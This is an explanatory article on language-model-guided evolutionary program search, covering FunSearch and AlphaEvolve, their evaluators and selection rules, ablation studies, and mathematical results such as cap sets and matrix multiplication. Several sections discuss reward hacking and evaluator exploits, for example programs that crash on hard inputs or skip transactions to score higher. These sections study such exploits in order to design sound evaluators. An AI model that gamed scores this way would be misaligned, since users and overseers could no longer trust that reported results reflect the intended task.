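# Language-model-guided evolutionary program search, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve: how the evaluator decides what is found

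## Searching for programs with a language model and an automatic score

Language-model-guided evolutionary program search is a method for finding algorithms by computer. A language model writes many versions of a program, called candidate programs, and a separate piece of code, called the evaluator, runs and scores each one. The model then builds on the highest-scoring candidates in the next round. After thousands or millions of candidates, the best one is sometimes better than anything people had written for the same task.

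Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems. The first, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), found new constructions for an open problem in pure mathematics and new rules for packing items into containers. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), works on whole files of code rather than a single function, and has been applied to mathematics and to Google's data centres, chips and language-model training. Related systems have followed, including the open-source OpenEvolve and AgenticEvolve. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve as evolutionary loops in which a language model supplies the variation.

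### The loop on a small example

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. If its training data includes enough programs, it can finish a half-written function or return an altered version of a complete one. The code it produces usually looks sensible but may not do what was intended, since language models also produce plausible text that is false. The evaluator therefore checks the code by running it.

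The other half of the method, the evolutionary algorithm, is decades older. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one. It copies the better ones with small changes (mutation), sometimes combines parts of two parents (crossover), and drops the worse ones (selection). The algorithm needs only a way to tell better candidates from worse and a source of changes that are sometimes improvements, so it can be used on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

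In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must immediately go into a box that still has room for it. The aim is to use as few boxes as possible. A version of this problem comes up whenever someone assigns jobs to machines. A small function can decide where each item goes. It takes the item's size and the space left in each open box, and returns a number for every box. The item goes into the box with the highest number. A common rule, best fit, is to choose the box that would have the least space left.

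Best fit can leave gaps too small to use. Suppose one box has 4 units of space left and another has 7, and items of size 3, 4 and 4 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 3 into the first box, which leaves a gap of 1. The first 4 then goes into the second box, and the other 4 needs a new box. A rule that avoided such small gaps would have put the 3 into the second box, and the two 4s would then have filled both boxes.

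An evolutionary search could start from best fit, prompt a language model for variants and run each one on a few hundred sequences of items. Many would crash or pack badly. One might subtract points from any box that would be left with a sliver of empty space, and so need fewer boxes. That variant would enter the population, appear in later prompts and lead to further variants. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues ran such a search with FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Several of the resulting rules put an item into the tightest box only if the fit is very close, and otherwise choose a box that keeps more usable space. On sequences of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more boxes than a theoretical lower bound on the optimum, while best fit used 3.79% more.

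### Mutation before and after language models

Genetic programming, the practice of evolving programs, long predates language models. *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming* (Burke, Hyde and Kendall, 2006) applied it to bin packing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that these early rules matched first fit, which puts each item in the first box with room. Work a year later matched best fit, and rules with a memory of earlier items could beat it.

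The older approach worked here, but it took a lot of preparation. *A genetic programming tutorial* lists what the user has to specify before a run: the inputs and constants that the program may use, the primitive functions it may be built from, the fitness measure and the settings of the run. Evolution cannot add inputs, constants or primitive functions that the user left out.

Mutations were the other difficulty. A classical mutation replaces a random piece of a program with another random piece. Changing even one symbol can stop a program from working at all, whereas a slight change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Designers therefore built some knowledge of code into the permitted edits. As *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains, they might let a mutation insert a whole if/else block, and treat the program as a tree instead of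 a string of characters. Such edits are less likely to break a program, but they limit the search to the units that the designers thought of.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, took the first step away from this. Public code repositories store each saved change to a program (a "diff") with a short message in which the programmer states its purpose. A model trained on these pairs takes a file and a message and predicts the edit. Used as a mutation operator, it proposes the kinds of changes people make to code. The messages could be generic, and those in the main experiment contained little more than the fact that someone had changed a certain function.

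A small test compared classical mutation with the diff model. The team took a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and put up to five bugs into it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor). They then measured how often a single mutation fixed every bug. For classical mutation, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and in 100,000 trials it never fixed all five. The diff model could fix all five at once, and its success rate fell mainly when the wrong divisor was added as the fifth bug. The function is close to a standard programming exercise, so the model's success may be partly due to correct versions in its training data.

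That explanation fits the main experiment less well. Its programs described two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, a domain that, according to Lehman and colleagues, did not appear in the model's training data. The score was the distance a robot travelled in simulation. The search sorted robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells and kept the highest-scoring robot in each. Each run started from one mediocre hand-written program and scored about a million candidates. Runs from nearly every starting program filled the grid with working designs.

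The team also tried general code models in place of the diff model on the bug-fixing test, using suitable prompts or an editing mode. These models did better, so a specially trained mutation operator was unnecessary. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) later set out the general scheme, which keeps the operators of genetic programming and implements them by prompting a language model.

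### Programs that build the solution

In bin packing the user wants a program, because future items are unknown, but in much of mathematics the user wants an object, such as a large set of points with some property. FunSearch still evolves code that constructs the object. Novikov and colleagues call the algorithm an instrumental goal in such cases and report that searching for it works surprisingly well compared with searching for the object directly. The idea has a precedent in hyper-heuristics, a field that Burke, Hyde and colleagues define in *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming* as searching a space of heuristics (rules of thumb for solving a problem) instead of a space of solutions.

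FunSearch searches for programs instead of the objects they generate mainly because the objects can be very large. For example, it found a collection of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each. A direct search for that list would have to get more than five million entries right. A few lines of code generate the whole collection, and changing one of those lines alters thousands of vectors together, in a consistent pattern. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch can handle such large cases because it leans towards objects with low complexity.

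This is a hypothesis, and it can only hold for objects with a pattern, because an object without one has no short program. Novikov and colleagues found that different kinds of program suited different problems. They suspect that code that builds the object directly works well for highly symmetric solutions, while for irregular ones it is better to evolve a program that searches for the object.

Another advantage of programs is that people can read them. The FunSearch team noticed that one evolved function treated groups of coordinates alike, and checked that the object it produced had this symmetry. They then restricted the next search to symmetric objects and got a better result. The symmetry would probably have been very hard to spot in a list of several hundred thousand vectors.

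### Easy to check, hard to solve

This method works only if candidates can be checked quickly. For many problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes an hour to fill in may take only a minute to verify. In bin packing, a computer scores a packing by counting the boxes and confirming that none is overfull. But finding the smallest possible number of boxes is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no fast method can always do it.

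The asymmetry is common but not universal. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Novikov and colleagues accordingly place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

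Besides running efficiently, the evaluator must give graded scores. If nearly every candidate scores zero, selection has little basis for choosing among them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues consider theorem proving a poor match for FunSearch because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof. A better match is satisfying as many logical conditions as possible, where the score can be the number satisfied.

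Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable includes both requirements and a less obvious one, low noise, which means that the check should track the real quality of a solution as tightly as possible. He also observes that it is fine for AlphaEvolve to "overfit" when the aim is to solve one open problem, because the program doesn't have to work on any other. This holds when the search is for a mathematical object, but a packing rule has to work on items that no one has seen yet.

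### The aim, the score and the result

What the user wants, what the evaluator measures and what the search finds can therefore differ. For example, a warehouse manager wants a packing rule that will use few boxes next month. The evaluator measures how many boxes a rule uses on some stored sequences of items, and the search finds whatever code the evaluator scores highest.

If the evaluator did not check the capacity of the boxes, the top-scoring program would put every item into a single box. FunSearch's packing evaluator prevents this by returning no score for an invalid packing, and the fixed code around the evolved function offers it only boxes with room for the item. It is harder to prevent a rule from depending on quirks of the stored sequences, which can make it perform worse on next month's items if they differ. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked for this by evolving a rule on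 generated sequences and then measuring it on separate benchmark sets, some with many more items.

An evaluator is sound if it never gives a good score to a candidate that fails the intended task. A sound evaluator may still reject good candidates, for instance because they exceed a time limit. Soundness also depends on the task. An evaluator that checks each box is sound for packing these particular sequences tightly, but not for packing next month's. For the manager, the number of boxes used on the stored sequences is a proxy score, meaning a score that usually rises with what is wanted but can also rise without it.

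Gaming means getting a high score in a way the evaluator's author did not intend, and an exploit is the flaw that makes it possible. Much of the literature calls gaming "reward hacking", the term *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* uses for such failures in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a robot arm meant to stack a block flipped it over instead. Calling this gaming does not imply a motive, since a function that overfills boxes stays in the population because of its score.

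Krakovna and colleagues make two points that also apply to program search. The first is that unexpected solutions range from brilliant to degenerate, with no objective way to sort them, so a search open enough to make surprising discoveries can also produce surprising exploits. The second is that a small error in the specification can be harmless under a weak optimiser but serious under a strong one, because only the strong one finds the intricate solution that exploits the error. In evolutionary search, the optimiser's strength corresponds to selection pressure, which is how many candidates the search tries and how heavily it prefers the best of them.

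### Selection outside the model

In the basic method, selection by the evaluator changes the store of programs but not the language model. FunSearch used an off-the-shelf model with frozen weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model outputs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) likewise describes AlphaEvolve as involving no training on the target problem. If a candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluator, its code goes into the store and then into later prompts, where the model can copy and refine it. If the same model starts another task with an empty store, no trace of the exploit remains.

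In some systems, the scores also change the language model, which can then learn from whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards. Lehman and colleagues later trained their diff model on the edits that the search had accepted, which greatly improved its results. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) mentions later systems that replace the evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning.

When the language model's weights are fixed, what the search finds depends almost entirely on the evaluator. The best-known results come mostly from problems where someone could write a strict evaluator, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that even AlphaEvolve users have run into unintended reward hacking. Did strict evaluators prevent reward hacking in the well-known cases, or only make it rarer and easier to notice? And what does the same search find when the evaluator is loose?

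## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generate, score and select programs

To start FunSearch, a user writes an evaluator and a first version of the program to improve. Most of that program, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the skeleton, never changes. In the bin-packing example, the skeleton feeds in the items and places each one in a box, and FunSearch rewrites only the short function that rates the boxes. That function starts as one line of code that implements best fit.

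The skeletons for mathematical problems are similar. To build a large set of vectors, for example, the fixed code sorts all possible vectors by a priority function, then goes down the list and adds each one that does not break the rules of the problem. FunSearch evolves the priority function, which can start by giving every vector the same priority. A skeleton excludes programs with a different structure, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues got better results with one. With a skeleton, the model writes only the part that nobody knows how to write well, and it cannot break the rest.

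### One iteration of FunSearch

FunSearch begins each iteration by building a prompt from two stored versions of the function, with the lower-scoring one first. It adds "v0" to the name of the first and "v1" to the name of the second, then writes the header of a new function, "v2", below them and leaves the body empty. The prompt looks like an unfinished file in which each version improves on the last, and the language model completes the file. With two versions to compare, the model can find a pattern and extend it. Prompts with two versions worked better than those with one, and adding more helped little.

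Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model hardly uses what it knows about the problem. They treat it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. Since a search needs about a million samples, they chose Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 further trained on code, over a better but slower model. Codey writes four continuations for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.

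The evaluator puts each new function into the skeleton and runs the resulting program in a sandbox, which blocks internet access and limits time and memory. For bin packing, the limits were five minutes and 5 GB. The program runs on several inputs, such as different sequences of items, and gets a score on each. FunSearch then combines these into an overall score, for instance by averaging them.

Functions that crash, exceed a limit or return something invalid do not enter the store. FunSearch also discards any function that calls an earlier version. Without that rule, the model could match the score of v1 by writing a v2 that only calls v1. In the pseudocode that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published with the paper, FunSearch still keeps a program that fails on some inputs if it works on at least one, and records only the scores it earned. The pseudocode does not specify how the overall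 score treats missing scores. If an average ignored them, a packing rule could raise its score by crashing on the hardest sequences.

FunSearch adds the surviving functions to the store, from which it builds later prompts. Many iterations run at the same time, typically with 15 copies of the model writing functions and about 150 evaluators testing them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an experiment with two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware.

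### Which programs enter the next prompt

One way FunSearch keeps its programs diverse is to divide them into ten subpopulations, called islands. If it always built its prompts from the two best programs, the store would soon fill up with near copies of them. The search would then stall once those programs had no easy improvements left, even if a weaker program could have led further. Each island starts with a copy of the first program. A prompt combines programs from one island only, and the functions that the model writes in reply go back to the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worst five, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

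Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters. Two programs belong to the same cluster if they have the same score on every input, even if their code differs. For example, two packing rules that both use 50, 52 and 49 boxes on three sequences share a cluster, while a rule that uses 49, 52 and 50 belongs to another, although its average is the same. FunSearch first picks a cluster and then a program inside it, so a hundred programs with identical scores on every input are together no more likely to be picked than a single program with the same average but different scores on individual inputs.

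The probability of picking cluster i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), with T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N).

Here sᵢ is the cluster's overall score, the sum runs over all clusters on the island, and n is the number of programs the island has stored. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set T₀ to 0.1 and N to 30,000, so T starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero while the island collects 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1.

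If an island has three clusters with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, FunSearch picks them with probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67% at T = 0.1. Once the island has stored 15,000 programs, T is 0.05 and the probabilities are about 2%, 12% and 87%. Shortly before T jumps back, FunSearch picks the best cluster almost every time. In each cycle, FunSearch therefore first tries a range of programs and then concentrates on the best.

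The formula depends on the differences between scores, so the evaluator's units affect the selection pressure. Suppose a packing rule's score is minus the average number of boxes it needs on 20 sequences. A new rule that saves one box on one sequence scores 0.05 higher, and at T = 0.1 its cluster is about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as the old rule's. If it saves one box on every sequence, it scores 1 higher and its cluster is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected, so it takes over its island almost at once.

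All programs in the chosen cluster have the same scores, and FunSearch is more likely to pick the shorter ones. This is one reason its programs tend to be concise enough for people to read.

### AlphaEvolve edits whole files

AlphaEvolve follows the same cycle, but Novikov and colleagues relaxed most of FunSearch's restrictions. The user marks one or more editable regions in existing code with special comments before and after each one. The code outside these regions is the skeleton and should stay fixed, though not every system of this kind enforces this. An editable region can contain several functions or most of a file, in any programming language. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python.

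AlphaEvolve prompts the model for edits, because rewriting a long file for every small change would be slow and would risk new mistakes. Each edit contains an exact copy of a passage from the current program and the text that should replace it, and AlphaEvolve makes the swap. In one example, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The model replies with two edits, one that enlarges the network from three blocks to six and one that switches to a different training algorithm. When the code is short, the user can have the model rewrite it completely instead.

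Many such edits can add up to a large change. AlphaEvolve produced the program behind its best-known matrix multiplication result by mutating a simple starting program 15 times, changing its optimiser, its initial values and the quantity it minimises.

AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more than FunSearch's. AlphaEvolve draws one program from its store as the parent for the model to edit, and several others as inspiration. The prompt shows their code and scores, and usually the output from running them. Users can add equations, code or research papers. They can also supply several wordings for a part of the prompt, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random to make the model's replies more varied. The language model can also propose instructions for later prompts, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a separate database and evolves alongside the programs.

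AlphaEvolve generates most of its candidate programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and occasionally gets a better one from Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but more capable. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but that AlphaEvolve improves with better underlying models. AlphaEvolve's richer prompts may be part of the reason, since they give a capable model more information to use.

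For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program starts with the best solution found so far and has a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs are good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning a solution that is already close to the best, so no single program has to be good at both.

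### Several scores, staged tests and MAP-Elites

An AlphaEvolve evaluator can return several scores, such as a classifier's accuracy and its average error. Using several scores often helped even when the user cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs with different strengths also differ in structure, so a prompt containing a mix of them leads the model to more varied ideas. Users can add ratings from a language model for qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

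To save time, the evaluator can test candidates in stages. A new program first runs on a few small cases and goes on to larger or harder ones only if it does well enough. The evaluator therefore spends little computing time on most broken programs. However, a program that does badly on the easy cases never reaches the hard ones, even if it would have done well there, so the choice of early tests affects which programs the search finds.

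AlphaEvolve's store combines ideas from islands and from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall. The user of MAP-Elites chooses a few features that describe a candidate and divides the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. The algorithm scores each new candidate and measures its features to find its cell. It stores the candidate there if the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score. The next parent can come from any occupied cell. *Evolution through Large Models* used this kind of grid for simulated robots.

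For packing rules, one feature could be how often a rule chooses the tightest box. A rule that rarely does so may at first need more boxes than best fit. MAP-Elites keeps it as long as it beats other rules that rarely choose the tightest box, and one of its descendants may eventually beat best fit. FunSearch would also store such a rule but seldom put it into a prompt, because the probability of choosing a cluster falls exponentially as its score decreases.

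Novikov and colleagues do not say which features AlphaEvolve uses, and they give no equivalent of FunSearch's selection formula, so outsiders cannot work out how strong AlphaEvolve's selection pressure is.

### Fewer candidates, longer evaluations

The two systems also divide their computing budgets very differently, as a comparison based mainly on Novikov and colleagues' figures shows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
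|---|---|---|
| Editable code | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | About a million | Thousands |
| One evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one CPU | Up to about 100 compute-hours, in parallel and on accelerator chips |
| Language model | One small, fast model | A fast model and a stronger one |
| Prompt | Earlier versions only | Earlier programs, scores, outputs and background material |
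| Scores | One | One or more |

At these limits, a million FunSearch evaluations of 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 CPU-hours, and 3,000 AlphaEvolve evaluations of 100 hours each would take 300,000. But FunSearch stayed far below its limit. The experiment whose cost Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated would use 160 evaluators for two days, or about 14 seconds per program. AlphaEvolve's longer evaluations let it work on problems where a single score requires training a neural network or running a large simulation.

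Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy". Users must start from code that already works. The documentation advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where existing algorithms give exact solutions. It also describes a search space where all candidates are functionally correct but only some perform well. Any edit by a language model can break a program, so this description holds only if the fixed code rules out incorrect behaviour or the evaluator catches it.

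Outside Google, researchers mostly study the method through open systems. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve's loop with islands and an archive of good programs. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer samples. EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it runs.

### What evolution adds to repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is a much simpler method that gives the model the same prompt thousands of times, scores every program it returns and keeps the best. Both methods use the evaluator in the same way, but evolutionary search also stores earlier programs so that the model can build on them.

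Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of FunSearch by removing them one at a time. Each version had five runs of up to about 2.5 million programs to build a specific set of 3,003 vectors. The full system built the complete set in two runs, and a version with only one earlier program in each prompt completed it in one run. The versions without evolution, without a skeleton or with a single island never completed it. When random hand-designed mutations replaced the language model, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs.

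Novikov and colleagues did a similar study of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication, where the goal was to use fewer steps, and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. One version removed evolution by giving the model the initial program every time, and another left the background material out of the prompt. For matrix multiplication, the team also tested versions that did not evolve the instructions, used only a small model, or allowed edits to only one function. They ran each version three times and plotted its average score against the share of the computing budget used. They report that every component made a significant difference.

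Three runs per version are too few for an exact statistical test to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. *AgenticEvolve* notes that with five runs of each method, the limit is 0.008. AlphaEvolve's curves also average over several versions of each problem, so they contain more information than three runs alone, but they are weak evidence for small differences between components.

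Small numbers of runs can reverse a ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers to many destinations, EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run but the highest for the best of 40. The best run length also varied. On a task of scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve did best with runs of about 40 iterations, although the team had allowed 200.

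A small study with more runs supports evolution over prompting alone. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. Each method was run ten times, and the model generated 64 programs per run. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs.

A comparison by number of programs ignores that an evolved program takes more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Its prompt contains earlier programs, which tend to get longer as the search goes on. The IBM team behind *Evolution or Illusion?* measured the difference in a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They used the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each pairing of the same three systems with five tasks,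 all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For each task, they also generated 8,000 programs independently, with only the task description as a prompt. An evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent one between 4,000 and 6,000, so the tokens used for one evolved program were enough for about six independent ones.

Evolution edits earlier solutions, while independent sampling starts fresh each time. With equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 pairings, and in one of these it was 1% lower. In the other three pairings, which all involved the Heilbronn problem, evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher. The problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the long path of improvements the problem offers, where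 repeated edits keep improving a good solution.

They conclude that evolution's reported advantage often comes from unequal budgets, but in their own results, removing exploits had a much larger effect than equalising budgets. With equal numbers of programs, 11 of the 15 pairings were already within 5%, and switching to equal tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve seemed to score five times as high as sampling, but its advantage fell to about 2% when the team excluded programs that skipped most of the transactions.

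Two further results favour evolution. The comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, because the independent samples ran out. By that point, extra independent samples improved the results little, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. The outcome also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, results on the two mathematical tasks were much the same as before, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat independent sampling by 6% to 59% on the three computing tasks, even with equal token budgets.

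The token study and AlphaEvolve's ablations are partly compatible, because the right budget for a comparison depends on whether generating or evaluating programs uses more compute. If an evaluation takes a second, most of the compute goes to generating tokens, and a fair comparison gives sampling about six times as many attempts as evolution. If an evaluation takes 100 compute-hours, six times as many attempts require six times as much evaluation, and the saving in tokens hardly matters. Comparing equal numbers of programs then better reflects the total compute used, and evolution does somewhat better in that comparison.

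A difference of a few percent can also determine whether a search sets a record. On circle packing, where the score is the sum of the radii of circles placed in a square, evolution beat repeated sampling by only 1% to 4%. On what appears to be the same problem, AlphaEvolve had raised the best known total by less than 0.1%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues report an average of 2.6360 for EvoX's best result in 40 runs. A score 4% lower would be about 2.53, far below even the old record. Repeated sampling can therefore produce a decent packing, but probably not a new record. Both of AlphaEvolve's ablation tasks were open problems of this sort, where only scores close to the best known ones are interesting.

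The case for building on earlier programs is therefore stronger than the case for any particular way of storing them. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found simple methods competitive with elaborate systems in several domains. They warn that an apparent gain from a new search method may come from something else, such as domain knowledge that competing methods lacked. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) propose dropping the population, along with its islands and archive, and repeatedly sampling edits to the solution the evaluator has scored highest so far.

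### Training the model during the search

Some systems also update the model's weights. EvoTune collects pairs of programs during the search and trains the model to prefer the better one of each pair, and ThetaEvolve uses reinforcement learning. *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) describes and modifies another, CALM ("Co-Evolution of Algorithms and Language Model").

CALM picks parent programs, builds a prompt and samples a group of responses. The evaluator scores the resulting programs, and CALM uses the scores to decide which programs to store and to reward each response according to how its program compares with the best parent in the prompt. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, this gives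 −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

Yuan and colleagues argue that beating a parent is a poor measure of a program's usefulness to the search. CALM stores a program only if its score differs from every score already in the store. It therefore rejects a program that improves on a weak parent but has the same score as a stored program, and it may store one that is worse than its parents. Yuan and colleagues instead propose search-value credit, which rewards a response only if its program enters the store and gives a higher reward the more likely CALM is to use that program as a parent.

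An experiment compared six versions of the system, including one without training, on four tasks with seven runs each. Search-value credit had the best average result on two routing problems and online bin packing, but not on the fourth task, in which a route should collect as many prizes as possible. Its lead is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between it and a version that puts extra weight on the highest rewards included zero on all four tasks.

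The team also gave the trained models identical prompts on the two routing problems. The models trained with search-value credit beat the best parent more often than those trained with CALM's original reward. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the weights. An exploit could also affect the weights, because search-value credit rewards a program for having a new score and good prospects as a parent, and an exploit with a high enough score has both.

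## Scores that check a mathematical object

An exploit is possible only when the evaluator gives a good score to something it should reject. This can hardly happen with some mathematical problems, because a few lines of code can check an answer completely. FunSearch's best-known result is on one of these, the cap set problem.

### Cap sets

The cap set problem is to find how large a cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, can be in an n-dimensional grid. The grid has three positions along each dimension, so each point can be written as a list of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their entries in each position add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would put three points on a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

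Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in the eight-dimensional grid of 6,561 points had 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts. The evaluator scores a valid set by its size, according to *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025), and gives an invalid set no score. The check is short because any two points determine the third point on their line. A program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 and confirm that the third point is never in the set. The check uses only whole numbers, so it needs no tolerance for rounding error.

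The skeleton makes cheating harder still, because its fixed code skips any point that would complete a line. The evolved priority function only sets the order in which the code tries the points. Even a function that returned random numbers would produce a valid cap set, though probably a small one. To get a false score, a program would have to tamper with the fixed code.

The evaluator does not measure originality. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which reimplements FunSearch, warns that any language model trained after FunSearch's publication may have had the record-breaking program in its training data. If such a model reaches 512, the set is still correct, but the model may have reproduced the published program.

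Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. Two copies of a cap set with s points in n dimensions combine into one with s² points in 2n dimensions, so a single example proves a growth factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension. The new set, with 512 points in eight dimensions, gives about 2.18, which is below the lower bound of 2.217 that Omar Fawzi, one of FunSearch's developers, says has been known since 2002. FunSearch raised the bound by searching for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors used to build enormous cap sets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the result the largest improvement in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025) has since reached 2.2203 with an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors. Searches of this kind cannot lower the best upper bound it cites, 2.756, because an example cannot prove that larger sets don't exist.

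For Ramsey numbers, too, a single example can prove a lower bound but not an upper bound. The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest number of dots for which, however one connects them with lines, some five are all connected to each other or some five have no connections among them. One network of 42 dots with no such group would prove that R(5,5) is more than 42, and a computer can check all 850,668 groups of five. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers.

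### Multiplying matrices

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, so a small reduction compounds. Repeatedly applying a 4×4 method that takes 48 multiplications instead of 49 would multiply two 4,096×4,096 matrices with about 12% fewer multiplications.

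An algorithm of this type is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. If the weights for product r are uᵣ, vᵣ and wᵣ, the algorithm is correct exactly when

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) · vᵣ(j) · wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for all i, j and k from 1 to 16. T(i, j, k) is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. This gives 4,096 equations, and the aim is to satisfy them all with as few products as possible.

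AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the weights by making many small adjustments to reduce the total error. The resulting weights are typically values like 0.4998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. For some systems of this kind, approximate solutions can get arbitrarily close to satisfying the equations with fewer products than any exact solution has. An evaluator that tolerates small errors could therefore reward an approximate solution even if no exact algorithm uses so few products.

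Novikov and colleagues avoid this by rounding each weight to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation. Computers can store these values and their products exactly, so the rounded weights either satisfy the equations or fail them. The rounding rejects some correct algorithms, such as those whose weights are thirds, but it never causes a wrong one to be accepted. The team mentioned the preference for integers and half-integers in the prompt, and the evolved program then included a penalty for weights far from these values, which grew during each run.

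The score combined the lowest number of products found with the share of random starting points that reached it. A program that reached the current best number from more starting points scored higher, even before any program found a lower number.

AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of scalar multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, it reduced the number from 66 to 63, and for two 4×4 matrices from 49 to 48. The 48-multiplication algorithm has complex coefficients but also works for matrices of real numbers. For two 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the record of 23.

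Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years in this setting. An earlier AI system had found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't work on blocks, so they don't help with larger matrices. However, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that a similar result had been announced before.

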